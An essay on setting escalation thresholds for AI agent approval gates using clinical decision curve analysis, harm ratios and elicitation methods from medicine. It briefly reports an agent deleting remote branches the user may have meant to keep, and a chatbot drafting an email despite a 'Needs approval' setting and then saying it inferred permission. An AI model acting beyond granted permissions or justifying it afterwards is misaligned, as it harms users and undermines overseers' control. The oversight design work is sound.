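# Setting escalation thresholds for AI agents with clinical decision curve analysis

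## Clinical risk thresholds and agent approval gates

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or send messages. An approval gate is the step at which the software around the agent allows a proposed action, sends it to a person, or refuses it. Anyone who sets up a gate has to decide how risky an action must look before it waits for a person. Doctors similarly have to decide how likely a disease must be before a treatment or biopsy is worth its harms. Medical researchers have worked on that problem since the 1970s. They take a judgment about how many false alarms one caught case is worth, convert it into a probability, and then test whether acting on a prediction is better than treating everyone or no one. Much of the arithmetic applies directly to agents, but the method is harder to use when errors can't be undone, when people disagree about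 how bad an error is, and when human reviewers overlook what is in front of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a gate decision, adapted from an internal log of incidents with its coding agent. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on the user's machine, a shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

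Stop the process just before the command runs. The gate's input is the proposed command and some record of what the user asked for. A rule, a model or a combination of the two now judges how likely it is that the user would not want this done. Three things can follow:

- **Allow.** The command runs at once. Either the tidying is finished or somebody's work is gone.
- **Ask.** The gate escalates: it pauses the action and sends it to a human reviewer, who spends some attention on it and, with luck, notices the word "remote".
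- **Refuse.** The command does not run, and the agent has to find another way, such as deleting local branches only.

Choosing the best of these requires more than a risk judgment. A 5% chance that the deletion is unwanted might be plenty of reason to ask, or far too little, depending on how bad the loss would be and how disruptive it would be to interrupt the user.

### How current coding agents do it

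*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements. In the first, the agent pauses for confirmation before every action that could matter. In the second, it acts and a person inspects the results before the work continues, which helps little if the agent has already deleted something. In the third, the agent runs freely until a sign of risk appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence.

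By default, Claude Code asks before running commands or modifying files, and users accept 93% of the prompts. Anthropic reports that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. Users tired of them could set a flag that skips them all. In 2026, Anthropic added a setting between these two, auto mode, in which a second model decides which actions to approve.

Most actions never reach the classifier, a model that sorts actions into "allow" and "block". Tools that only read or search are on a fixed list of safe tools, and edits inside the project folder are allowed because version control keeps the earlier text. Everything else, including a shell command that deletes branches, goes to the classifier. Its first stage is a fast filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking and gives only a yes or no. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage reviews it with written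 reasoning. Both stages use the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot sway the decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer approach. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

So auto mode mainly uses "allow" and "refuse", with "ask" as a backstop, and a mistaken block now leads to a retry instead of taking up a person's attention. The classifier's risk threshold is implicit in the wording of its prompt, such as the phrase about erring on the side of blocking, and nobody has written it down as a number.

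Other products have moved the same way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended toward one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automated review that users can barely inspect or adjust. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer that is off by default but covers every tool in the session once turned on. The Claude chatbot's behavior was less clear. With a permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked about this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

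### Counting a gate's errors

Four terms from medical testing describe how well a gate sorts actions. In an invented example, 1,000 actions reach a gate and 20 are harmful, meaning that the responsible people would not have wanted them carried out.

| | Gate escalates | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 (caught) | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 (false alarms) | 931 | 980 |
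| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of actions reaching the gate that are harmful, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Doctors call it prevalence. **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful actions that the gate catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that it stops, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Medical papers more often give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Only about one in four of the 65 escalated actions is harmful, even with a 5% false positive rate, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

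**Calibration** doesn't show up in the table, because it concerns probabilities and the table records only yes or no. A risk score is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in ten actions scored at 10% should turn out harmful. A score can rank actions perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a cancer model whose outputs someone divides by ten. The ranking of patients doesn't change, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and doesn't get a biopsy. Dividing an agent's risk scores by ten would likewise let dangerous actions pass a gate with a fixed cut-off, even though the scores still ranked them correctly.

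Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, counts a wiped branch and a needless prompt as equal errors. The gate in the table is right 947 times out of 1,000, or 94.7%. A gate that allowed everything would be right 980 times, or 98%, but would let through all 20 harmful actions.

### How medicine arrived at decision curves

In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer imagined a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease and has no further test to order. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the problem as finding the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. That probability depends only on the ratio between the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease and its harm to a patient who does not. The larger the benefit relative to the harm, the lower the probability at which treatment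 makes sense.

In 1980 the same two authors extended the analysis to include a test that can be wrong and may itself do harm. This produces two thresholds, and testing is worthwhile only between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result would not justify the test and what follows from it. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would not be convincing enough to justify withholding treatment.

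Djulbegovic and colleagues count the threshold model among the most important advances in medical decision-making, but say that clinicians have not used it widely. Its thresholds tended to look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

Statistical prediction models multiplied in the meantime, and researchers mostly judged them by accuracy measures. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) objected that these measures do not address clinical consequences, while a full decision analysis is cumbersome and often needs extra data. They reversed the older method by starting with the threshold and inferring from it how the patient weighs a needless treatment against a missed disease. If a patient would accept treatment at a 10% risk but not at 9%, the weighting follows from that choice, so no separate study is needed to establish it. The model's net benefit at each threshold can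 then be computed from the data set used to test it. Net benefit is the true positives per patient minus the false positives per patient, with the false positives multiplied by the odds of the threshold. Plotting net benefit against the threshold gives the decision curve.

In their guide, Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, of whom 10% have high-grade prostate cancer. One doctor would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer. That is a threshold probability of 10%, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another doctor, with an older patient who dreads the procedure, might want a higher risk before doing a biopsy. The decision curve covers the range of thresholds that a reasonable person could hold, in this case up to 20%, instead of a single threshold.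 It compares the prediction model with two default policies, biopsy for every man and biopsy for none. The model does best at nearly every threshold in the range. Below 2 or 3%, however, biopsy for every man does slightly better, so a patient that worried about cancer should skip the model and have the biopsy.

Vickers and colleagues argue that a person who will not name any threshold cannot use a prediction. In their view, if nobody can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the model cannot guide a decision and there is nothing to evaluate.

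### Matching the clinic to the gate

| In the clinic | At the approval gate |
|---|---|
| Patient | Proposed action |
| Disease | Harmful action |
| Prevalence | Base rate |
| Predicted risk of disease | Estimated probability that the action is harmful |
| Biopsy | Human review |
| Missed cancer | Miss: a harmful action that the gate allows |
| Unnecessary biopsy | False alarm: a harmless action that the gate escalates |
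| Treatment without a biopsy | Refusal without review |
| Treat all | Ask about everything |
| Treat none | Allow everything |

Both default policies already exist as product settings. Claude Code's ordinary mode comes close to "ask about everything", and the flag that skips all prompts is "allow everything". Anthropic compares auto mode's classifier with these two settings when it discusses whether the classifier's misses are acceptable. It describes the classifier as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip every prompt, but arguably a step back for people who approve each action carefully by hand. A decision curve makes the same comparison, but Anthropic makes it in words and without a harm ratio, which is the number of false alarms worth accepting to catch one harmful action.

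A gate with three outcomes resembles the 1980 version of the clinical model more than the 1975 version. The gate allows low-risk actions and refuses very risky ones. Human review is worthwhile only for the actions in between, a range called the review zone. Auto mode would block the branch deletion outright, so that action is above the upper threshold.

The biopsy row fits least well. The prostate example counts every high-grade cancer that goes to biopsy as found, but a human reviewer may still approve a harmful action, especially after approving many harmless ones in a row.

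The disease row needs care for a different reason. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the classic threshold fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The chance of the outcome is then counted twice, in the probability of disease and in the benefit of treating it. A gate's designers could make the same mistake. Suppose the risk score is the probability that a deletion destroys work somebody needed. The harm of a miss is then the full harm of losing needed work. A team that lowers this figure because most old branches are worthless counts the same probability twice. Designers can avoid this if they define a harmful action by what the responsible people would have wanted, so that the amount of damage counts only toward the harm of a miss.

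As of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply decision curve analysis by name to an approval gate for AI agents, though some come close. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that take a patient's history, order tests and submit a diagnosis. They suggest that hospitals could set the gate using decision curve analysis and unequal harm weights. They set their own without it, automatically accepting the best-supported half of cases provided they could be statistically confident that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses were right. This target counts every wrong diagnosis equally. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends decision curves for predictions tied to a clear clinical action, such as screening or triage, and discusses escalation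 to a clinician in the same passage, under calibration.

Other work applies this logic without using its name. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, use the 1980 threshold to measure when a second opinion would change what a chest X-ray model recommends. Among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 11.2% at a threshold of 1/2 and in 97.4% at a threshold of 5/6, with the same readers and images. The value of a human check therefore depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is, since that sets the threshold, even when the human's skill stays fixed.

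*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when a simulated robot seems about to fail. It compared acting on the alarms with never intervening, which is equivalent to "treat none" in decision curve analysis. The monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments based on conventional measures of detection and timing, but none of the 15 monitors did better than never intervening when judged by the losses from stopping and resetting the robot. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for AI agents, between letting an attempt continue and restarting it with the remaining budget.

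The closest related work is on coding agents. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labelled 125 deliberately difficult agent actions by hand and plotted the expected loss of a gate at every cut-off on its risk score. A false alarm counted as 1, and letting through an action that belonged in the "blocked" category counted as 50. With those weights, escalating almost everything gave the lowest expected loss. A decision curve would have shown results across a range of relative weights along the horizontal axis, which matters because Turan says that 50 was a chosen value and that a less extreme one would move the best policy away from escalating everything.

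## Turning a harm ratio into a threshold

When a gate can only allow or escalate, each action ends in one of four ways, and each outcome carries some harm. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through the clinical version with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. They measure the harm of each outcome as the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill.

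| Cost | At the gate | In the clinic | Ovarian cancer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_TP | Harmful action, escalated | Cancer, treated | 15 |
| C_FP | Harmless action, escalated | Benign tumor, operated on | 5 |
| C_FN | Harmful action, allowed | Cancer, missed | 95 |
| C_TN | Harmless action, allowed | Benign tumor, left alone | 0 |

Suppose an action is harmful with probability p. Escalating it costs p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and allowing it costs p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN. Allowing is cheaper when p is low and escalating is cheaper when p is high. The threshold probability t is the value of p at which the two are equal:

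t × (C_FN − C_TP) = (1 − t) × (C_FP − C_TN)

The first bracket is the benefit of catching a harmful action, B. The second is the cost of a false alarm, H. Solving for t gives

t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN) = H / (H + B) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

B/H is the harm ratio, and Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute the last form to Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 paper. Doubling both B and H, or measuring them in hours instead of dollars, leaves t unchanged. The base rate is not in the formula, so as long as the risk estimates are calibrated, it affects how many actions cross the threshold but not the threshold itself.

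In the ovarian example, a missed cancer has a harm of 95 because of the delay and because a general surgeon may treat it. A detected cancer still has a harm of 15, since some patients die anyway and treatment is itself harmful. The benefit of detecting a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80. Needless surgery has a harm of 5 because of its complications, so the harm ratio is 80/5, or 16 to 1, and the threshold is 5/85, about 6%.

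These numbers are rough, and doctors disagree about them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives 10% as the usual recommended threshold for ADNEX when the choice is between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 false positives per true positive at the low end and 1.5 at the high end.

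### Paying the reviewer every time

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a version of this formula for a language model that makes a decision and then either carries it out or escalates it to a person. Escalating costs c_l, the person's labor. Carrying out a wrong decision costs c_w, and carrying out a right one costs nothing. Acting therefore costs (1 − confidence) × c_w on average, so the model should act only if its confidence exceeds 1 − c_l/c_w. The paper tests this rule on eight language models.

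To get this from the clinical formula, set C_TP and C_FP both to c_l, C_FN to c_w and C_TN to zero:

t = c_l / (c_l + c_w − c_l − 0) = c_l / c_w

A risk above c_l/c_w is the same as a confidence below 1 − c_l/c_w. The agent rule is the clinical rule for a reviewer who is always right and costs the same whether or not the action is harmful.

Catches take up the reviewer's time too, so a catch is worth c_w − c_l, and the harm ratio is c_w/c_l − 1. The 1 is easy to forget. If a miss is four times as bad as a review, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%, but if a catch is worth four false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. At a risk of 25%, four reviews produce one catch and three false alarms, and the four reviews together are exactly as bad as the miss they prevent. At 20%, it takes five reviews to produce one catch, and the other four are false alarms.

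Medical papers describe the harm ratio loosely. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, and infers that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts with a missed cancer being four times worse and derives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Both are correct if the harm of missing the cancer is what remains after subtracting the harm of the biopsy that the patient would have needed anyway. Someone who applies the same wording to an escalation gate, but counts the full harm of a miss as four times the harm of a review, should use a threshold of 1/4, or 25%.

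One way to avoid the confusion is to ask how many total reviews a person would accept to catch one harmful action. If the answer is N, the threshold is 1/N, as with the doctor whose limit was ten biopsies per cancer. Whether the number counts reviews or false alarms matters little at high ratios. If it is 100 instead of four, the threshold is 1% when counting reviews and 0.99% when counting false alarms.

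Turan's cost table for coding agents mixes the two conventions. Escalating a harmless or forbidden action costs 1, but escalating an action that needs approval costs nothing. Allowing an action that needs approval costs 5, so the threshold for these actions is 1/(1 + 5), about 17%. It would be 20% if the table included the reviewer's time for them. The table does include that time for forbidden actions, which cost 50 to allow, so their threshold is 1/50, or 2%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people easily write cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines, and recommends measuring every outcome from the situation just before the decision.

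### What a catch is worth

The benefit of a catch is the harm that review averts, which may be much less than the harm the action would do. Djulbegovic and colleagues illustrate this with rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In a trial of patients who had already had a clot, 7.1% of those on placebo had another, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug carried a 4.8% risk of major bleeding. If the drug prevented every clot, a patient who minded a bleed as much as a clot should take it once the risk of recurrence passed 4.8%. Since it prevents only 81.2% of them, the threshold rises to 4.8/0.812, or 5.9%. For a drug half as effective, the threshold would be 11.8%.

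If review at a gate averts a share s of the loss, the threshold becomes c_l / (s × c_w). *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition to choose among several kinds of check on an agent's tool calls. A check is worth running only if the expected harm it removes exceeds its cost. The paper's simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of failures and automatic verification removes 58%. With those figures, if the two checks cost the same, the threshold for verification would be about two-thirds higher than for human approval.

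The threshold also depends on how the remedy fails. If a review costs 2% as much as an error and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is a 2% chance of error. If the reviewer misses one harmful action in ten but never stops a harmless one, the threshold rises only to 2.2%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyzes a small model that can hand its task to a larger one, which then produces its own answer. If we ignore the cost of letting the small model finish, it should hand over when its chance of success is below the larger model's chance minus the ratio of the handover cost to the cost of an error. When the larger model is always right, this is the same as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule. But if the larger model is right 90% of the time and a handover costs 2% as much as an error, the threshold rises from 2% to 12%, because the larger model can also get wrong a task that the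 small one would have got right.

A reviewer may also recognize an error without being able to fix it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed review of one in five. They compared ranking the answers by risk alone with ranking them by risk, severity and ease of correction together. Both methods left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the evidence was sufficient to correct about 43 of the wrong answers picked by risk alone, compared with 102 of those picked by the combined ranking. The scoring gives no credit for withholding a wrong answer, which a reviewer at an approval gate can do, so I expect the gap to be smaller there.

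### One cut-off for every action

A team that tells its agent to act only when it is "90% confident" has set the threshold probability of error at 10%. With a reliable reviewer, this implies that every error costs ten times as much as a review. That ratio is too high for a small refund, which might cost the company only as much as a few minutes' wages, and far too low for deleting a customer database.

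Elkan illustrates this with a bank that loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% of the amount on a legitimate one. In his illustrative figures, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. By the threshold formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the risk of fraud passes 15.5%. It should refuse a $5,000 payment once the risk passes 2.3%, even though a payment just over that threshold is almost certainly legitimate.

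*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar results for voice assistants, which can ask the user a question before acting. It sets the value of a correct action at 1 and the effort of answering a question at 0.3. An error loses the value of the correct action and adds a penalty. The assistant needs 85% confidence to act without asking if the penalty is 1, as for something easily reversed, and 97% if it is 10. Questions sometimes fail because users mishear them or walk away. Under the same formula, if one question in five fails and leaving the request undone carries no further penalty, the required confidence drops to 75% and about 95%, respectively.

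Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of ignoring consequences. They ran 6,000 sequences of 20 actions, repeated with 20 random seeds, and gave each gate the same choice of checks and the same computing budget. When the gate ranked actions by the probability of failure alone, 14.75% of sequences included a seriously harmful failure. When it ranked them by probability multiplied by consequence, 5.82% did. Some of that improvement came from more human review, since the second gate sent 12.6% of actions for approval and the first sent 6.9%. The simulation supplied each gate with estimates of the consequences, which a real team would have to produce itself.

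A single number can still work if it measures expected loss rather than probability. The agent escalates whenever the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that review would avert, exceeds the loss caused by the review itself. The probability threshold then changes with the stakes, so nobody has to set it separately for each tool.

### Cut-offs taken from data

Many teams choose a cut-off by trying several on labeled examples and keeping the one with the best score. Their choice of score includes a judgment about harms, even though the method seems to avoid one.

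Accuracy counts every error equally, so maximizing it implies a harm ratio of 1 and, as Elkan notes, a threshold of 50%. In real data, the cut-off with the fewest errors can differ from 50%. It was 31% in the ADNEX data that Wynants and colleagues used, probably because of imperfect calibration and chance. Suppose the model is applied to 1,000 women, of whom 410 have cancer, the same proportion as in that data. At a 6% threshold, it misses about 8 cancers and recommends about 230 needless interventions. At 31%, it misses about 49 cancers and recommends about 89 needless interventions. The more accurate cut-off therefore avoids about 140 needless interventions but misses 41 more cancers, which at a harm ratio of 16 to 1 are as bad as 656 needless interventions.

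The Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is a popular alternative. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves that it gives equal weight to false positives and false negatives only when half the population has the disease. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes the index as weighting them equally, which is not true at other prevalences. At a prevalence of 25%, the index counts one missed case as heavily as three false alarms, and at 75% it counts one false alarm as heavily as three missed cases.

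For example, suppose a gate receives 20 harmful actions and 980 harmless ones. One more catch raises sensitivity by 1/20, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/980. A catch therefore counts as much as 49 false alarms, which implies a threshold of 2%, the same as the base rate. If a better agent proposes only one harmful action in 1,000, the implied harm ratio rises to 999 to 1, even though losing a branch does as much harm as before. Smits objects to using the index by default but does not reject it outright, since a cheap screening test for a rare disease may well call for a high ratio.

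Once someone has stated the costs, data can still help set the threshold. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system that sends a language model's doubtful classifications to human reviewers. It calculates the cost of review as the time taken multiplied by the reviewer's hourly rate, sets a separate cost for an undetected error, and then tunes the threshold on held-out examples. When scores are poorly calibrated, tuning is safer than applying the formula directly because it can compensate for scores that are too high or too low.

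### Thresholds for three agent actions

The following costs are invented. A review takes two minutes of work by someone paid $60 an hour, so it costs $2. On average, it averts 80% of the loss from a harmful action. The gate can allow an action or ask for a review, but it cannot refuse the action outright.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Loss averted by review | Harm ratio | Threshold probability | Confidence needed to act |
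|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $10 to a customer | $10 | $8 | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Delete old branches on a shared server | $500 | $400 | 199 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Delete a customer database | $100,000 | $80,000 | 39,999 | 0.0025% | 99.9975% |

For the branches, the four costs are C_FP = 2, C_TN = 0, C_FN = 500 and C_TP = 102. C_TP is the $2 review plus the $100 of loss that the review fails to prevent. The formula gives a threshold of 2/(2 + 500 − 102 − 0), or 0.5%. With a perfect reviewer, the three thresholds would be 20%, 0.4% and 0.002%.

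The "90% confident" rule sends a refund with a 15% chance of being wrong to a $2 review that averts an average loss of $1.20. It lets a database deletion with a 5% chance of being wrong go ahead, although a $2 review would have averted an average loss of $4,000. The correct threshold for the deletion is a 1 in 40,000 chance of being wrong. Few risk scores are likely to be reliable at probabilities that low, so in practice the gate should send every deletion to a reviewer.

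## Asking people for a harm ratio

The thresholds for refunds, branches and databases are based on made-up dollar costs. A real team will rarely have such figures for every kind of action, so it has to ask people how they weigh a loss against an interruption. Decision analysts call this elicitation. Medical researchers have tried several methods, and the answers depend a good deal on which one they use.

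### How many for one

The simplest method is to ask a doctor to imagine patients in similar health, with similar feelings about biopsies and cancer, and name the most biopsies they would do to find one cancer. The threshold is one divided by that number. Vickers and colleagues describe another method, which starts from risks where nobody would dispute the decision, such as 2% and 98%, and moves inward until the doctor hesitates.

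In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 general practitioners in England how many urgent referrals of patients without cancer would be acceptable for each cancer found. The national guideline sets the referral threshold at 3%, or about 32 referrals of patients without cancer for each cancer found. Answers could not go above 100, so no doctor could express a threshold below about 1%.

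Letting people write any number removes that ceiling and brings in some odd replies. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked 214 hospital physicians how many patients they would treat with a clot-preventing drug to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50 and the answers ranged from 1 to 1,000, after the researchers discarded answers of 2,000 and 1,000,000 as outliers. Discarding them is defensible for a drug that causes bleeding. But an answer in the thousands may be sincere at a gate, since the made-up costs of deleting a customer database gave a harm ratio of 39,999.

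The wording of the clot question also matters, because it counts patients treated per clot *prevented* and the drug prevents only 46% of clots. An answer of 50 therefore implies a threshold of 1/(50 × 0.46), or 4.3%. (The paper gives 5.4%, which does not follow from those figures.) A question about reviews per harmful action *caught* likewise leaves out any damage the review fails to avert.

Few people can say why their limit is ten and not twelve. They can more easily name one number that is clearly worth it and another that is clearly too many, which gives a range of thresholds. The 2024 guidance *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends settling the thresholds before the analysis, in discussion with clinical experts and patient groups, and says to expect a range because one value is unlikely to suit everybody. Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing thresholds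 from the results, such as recommending 30% to 40% because a model does well in that range.

A range also depends on what people think they are catching. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, talked to clinicians and settled on 10% to 40% as reasonable for a biopsy to find prostate cancer in general. Vickers and colleagues stop at 20%, but their range is for high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment, so finding a case is worth more biopsies.

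### Gambles and trade-offs

Health economists have two older methods for scoring how bad an outcome is. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with a health problem and taking a treatment that either cures it or kills them. The interviewer changes the odds until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 90% chance of cure, life with the problem scores 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In a time trade-off, the respondent chooses between a longer life with the problem and a shorter healthy one. If they find ten years with the problem as good as nine healthy years, life with the problem also scores 0.9.

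To get a threshold from either answer, an analyst has to score all four outcomes and put the scores into the threshold formula. Suppose a treated disease scores 0.80, an untreated one 0.60, needless treatment 0.98, and having neither disease nor treatment scores 1. Catching the disease then gains 0.20 and a false alarm loses 0.02, so the harm ratio is 10 and the threshold is 9%. If needless treatment really scores 0.96, the ratio falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 17%, so an error of 0.02 in scoring the milder harm nearly doubles it.

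Errors of that kind are hard to avoid. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, note that the two methods usually give different scores for the same state of health. They measured how much more heavily each respondent weighed losses than gains, how the respondent distorted probabilities, and how the value of extra years depended on how many there were. Once they corrected for all three, the differences disappeared for the three health problems they tested. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, say that time trade-off scores are biased upward when people care less about distant years or dislike giving up years they already have. Tsalatsanis and colleagues add that both methods are slow and mentally demanding.

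The standard gamble and the time trade-off are both simpler at a gate, because the answers don't have to be converted to a health scale. In the gamble, the person chooses between a prompt now and a chance of losing the branch, such as 1 in 1,000. The threshold is the chance at which they have no preference. In the trade-off, the person states how much working time they would give up to get the branch back. If they say eight hours, that equals 240 two-minute reviews, so with a perfect reviewer the threshold is 1/240, or about 0.4%. The time trade-off looks better for rare harms, since people don't have to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

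### Rating regret

Tsalatsanis and colleagues wanted something as quick as a rating scale that still captured the trade-off, so they used two scales. The physician rates from 0 to 100 how much regret they would feel after failing to give a necessary treatment, and then how much they would feel after giving an unnecessary one. The threshold is

t = 1 / (1 + regret of omission / regret of commission)

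A physician who rates regret at 60 for omission and 30 for commission finds omission twice as bad, which gives a threshold of 1/3, or 33%. Ratings of 50 and 10 give 17%, and ratings of 70 and 60 give 46%. Pauker and Kassirer derived the same formula using benefits and harms instead of regret.

The physician rates the whole experience of being wrong, including harms that nobody has measured. This makes the method fast but hides which harms went into the rating. The scales also work badly when one error is much worse than the other. The largest ratio they allow in whole numbers is 100 to 1. Someone who rates a lost branch at 100 and a needless prompt at 1 has a threshold of about 1%, and changing the 1 to a 2 roughly doubles it. If a person feels no regret about a needless prompt, the threshold is zero and the gate should ask about everything. Tsalatsanis and colleagues wrongly give 100% for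 this case.

They also ask how many mistakes a physician could tolerate. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of cancer, and 20 have it. If the physician would accept leaving one of those 20 without a biopsy, they take that rate, 5%, as the risk below which the physician can comfortably do nothing. The same hypothetical physician has a threshold of 17% on the regret scales. Between 5% and 17%, the physician would therefore be uncomfortable skipping the biopsy, even though the risk is below the regret-scale threshold.

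### Sharing out 100 points

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried a method adapted from the nominal group technique, a formal procedure for reaching consensus. The group lists every harm of acting unnecessarily and every harm of failing to act when action was needed. A facilitator merges these into clear, non-overlapping statements. Participants rate how important each harm is to avoid, discuss the ratings, and then each divide 100 points among all the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of unnecessary action. If those harms get 24 points and the harms of inaction get 76, the threshold is 24%.

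The researchers tested the method with 95 postgraduate students, most of them doctors, in seven groups. Four groups decided when to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis, and their final thresholds were between 50% and 53%. One of these groups lowered its threshold from 61% to 52% when its members divided the points a second time. Two groups considered when to switch a patient to second-line HIV drugs, and their thresholds were much further apart, at 24% and about 42%.

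Of the two HIV groups, the one with the lower threshold listed four harms of needless switching and seven of failing to switch, while the other listed seven and six. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that mentioning more harms on one side led participants to give that side more points. But a group discussing isolation for COVID-19 listed more harms of needless isolation and still gave them fewer points. The facilitators noticed that participants gave extra weight to harms someone had illustrated with a memorable patient, and argued about how terrible death would be without considering how rarely a wrong decision would cause it. A facilitator can also bias the result by spending longer on one list or questioning only the people who gave low ratings.

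For a gate, the list may be more useful than the points. It can include harms that an engineer would otherwise forget, such as a colleague having to stop work while someone restores a branch. But with whole points, the lowest possible threshold above zero is 1%, twice the threshold in the branch example.

### Comparing answers with calculations and practice

The widest gap between clinicians' stated harm ratios and calculated ones is for tuberculosis. Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (2014), in *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who might have the disease despite a negative sputum test. On a ten-point scale, the median physician rated the harm of leaving tuberculosis untreated at 9 and the harm of needless treatment at 3. The median ratio was 3,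 which corresponds to a treatment threshold of 25%. The ratio calculated from published rates of death and illness was 16, which corresponds to a threshold of 5.9%.

The physicians got one fact badly wrong, putting the risk of dying from the treatment at 0.7%, about eight times the published 0.09%. Yet when the researchers put the physicians' own estimates into the formula, the threshold was 2.9%, even lower than the one from published data. So mistaken facts do not explain why the physicians' ratio was so low. Most of the gap seems to arise when people combine the facts into one judgment. The scale may also have contributed, since ten points leave little room for a ratio of 16, although the interviewers let people go above 10.

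de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five such studies and found the same pattern. Physicians put the threshold at 20% to 50%, while calculations mostly put it at 2% to 3%. In one of the studies, 28 Rwandan clinicians gave an intuitive threshold of 52.5%, and a calculation from their own estimates gave 2.8%. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised it to 11.9%.

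That last figure is a reason to doubt that the calculation is right and the clinicians are simply mistaken. A formula that counts only death and illness leaves out the price of treatment and the strain on a crowded clinic. Clinicians may also feel that a death they caused is worse than one they failed to prevent. But adding cost and regret to the calculation closed only a small part of the gap in Rwanda.

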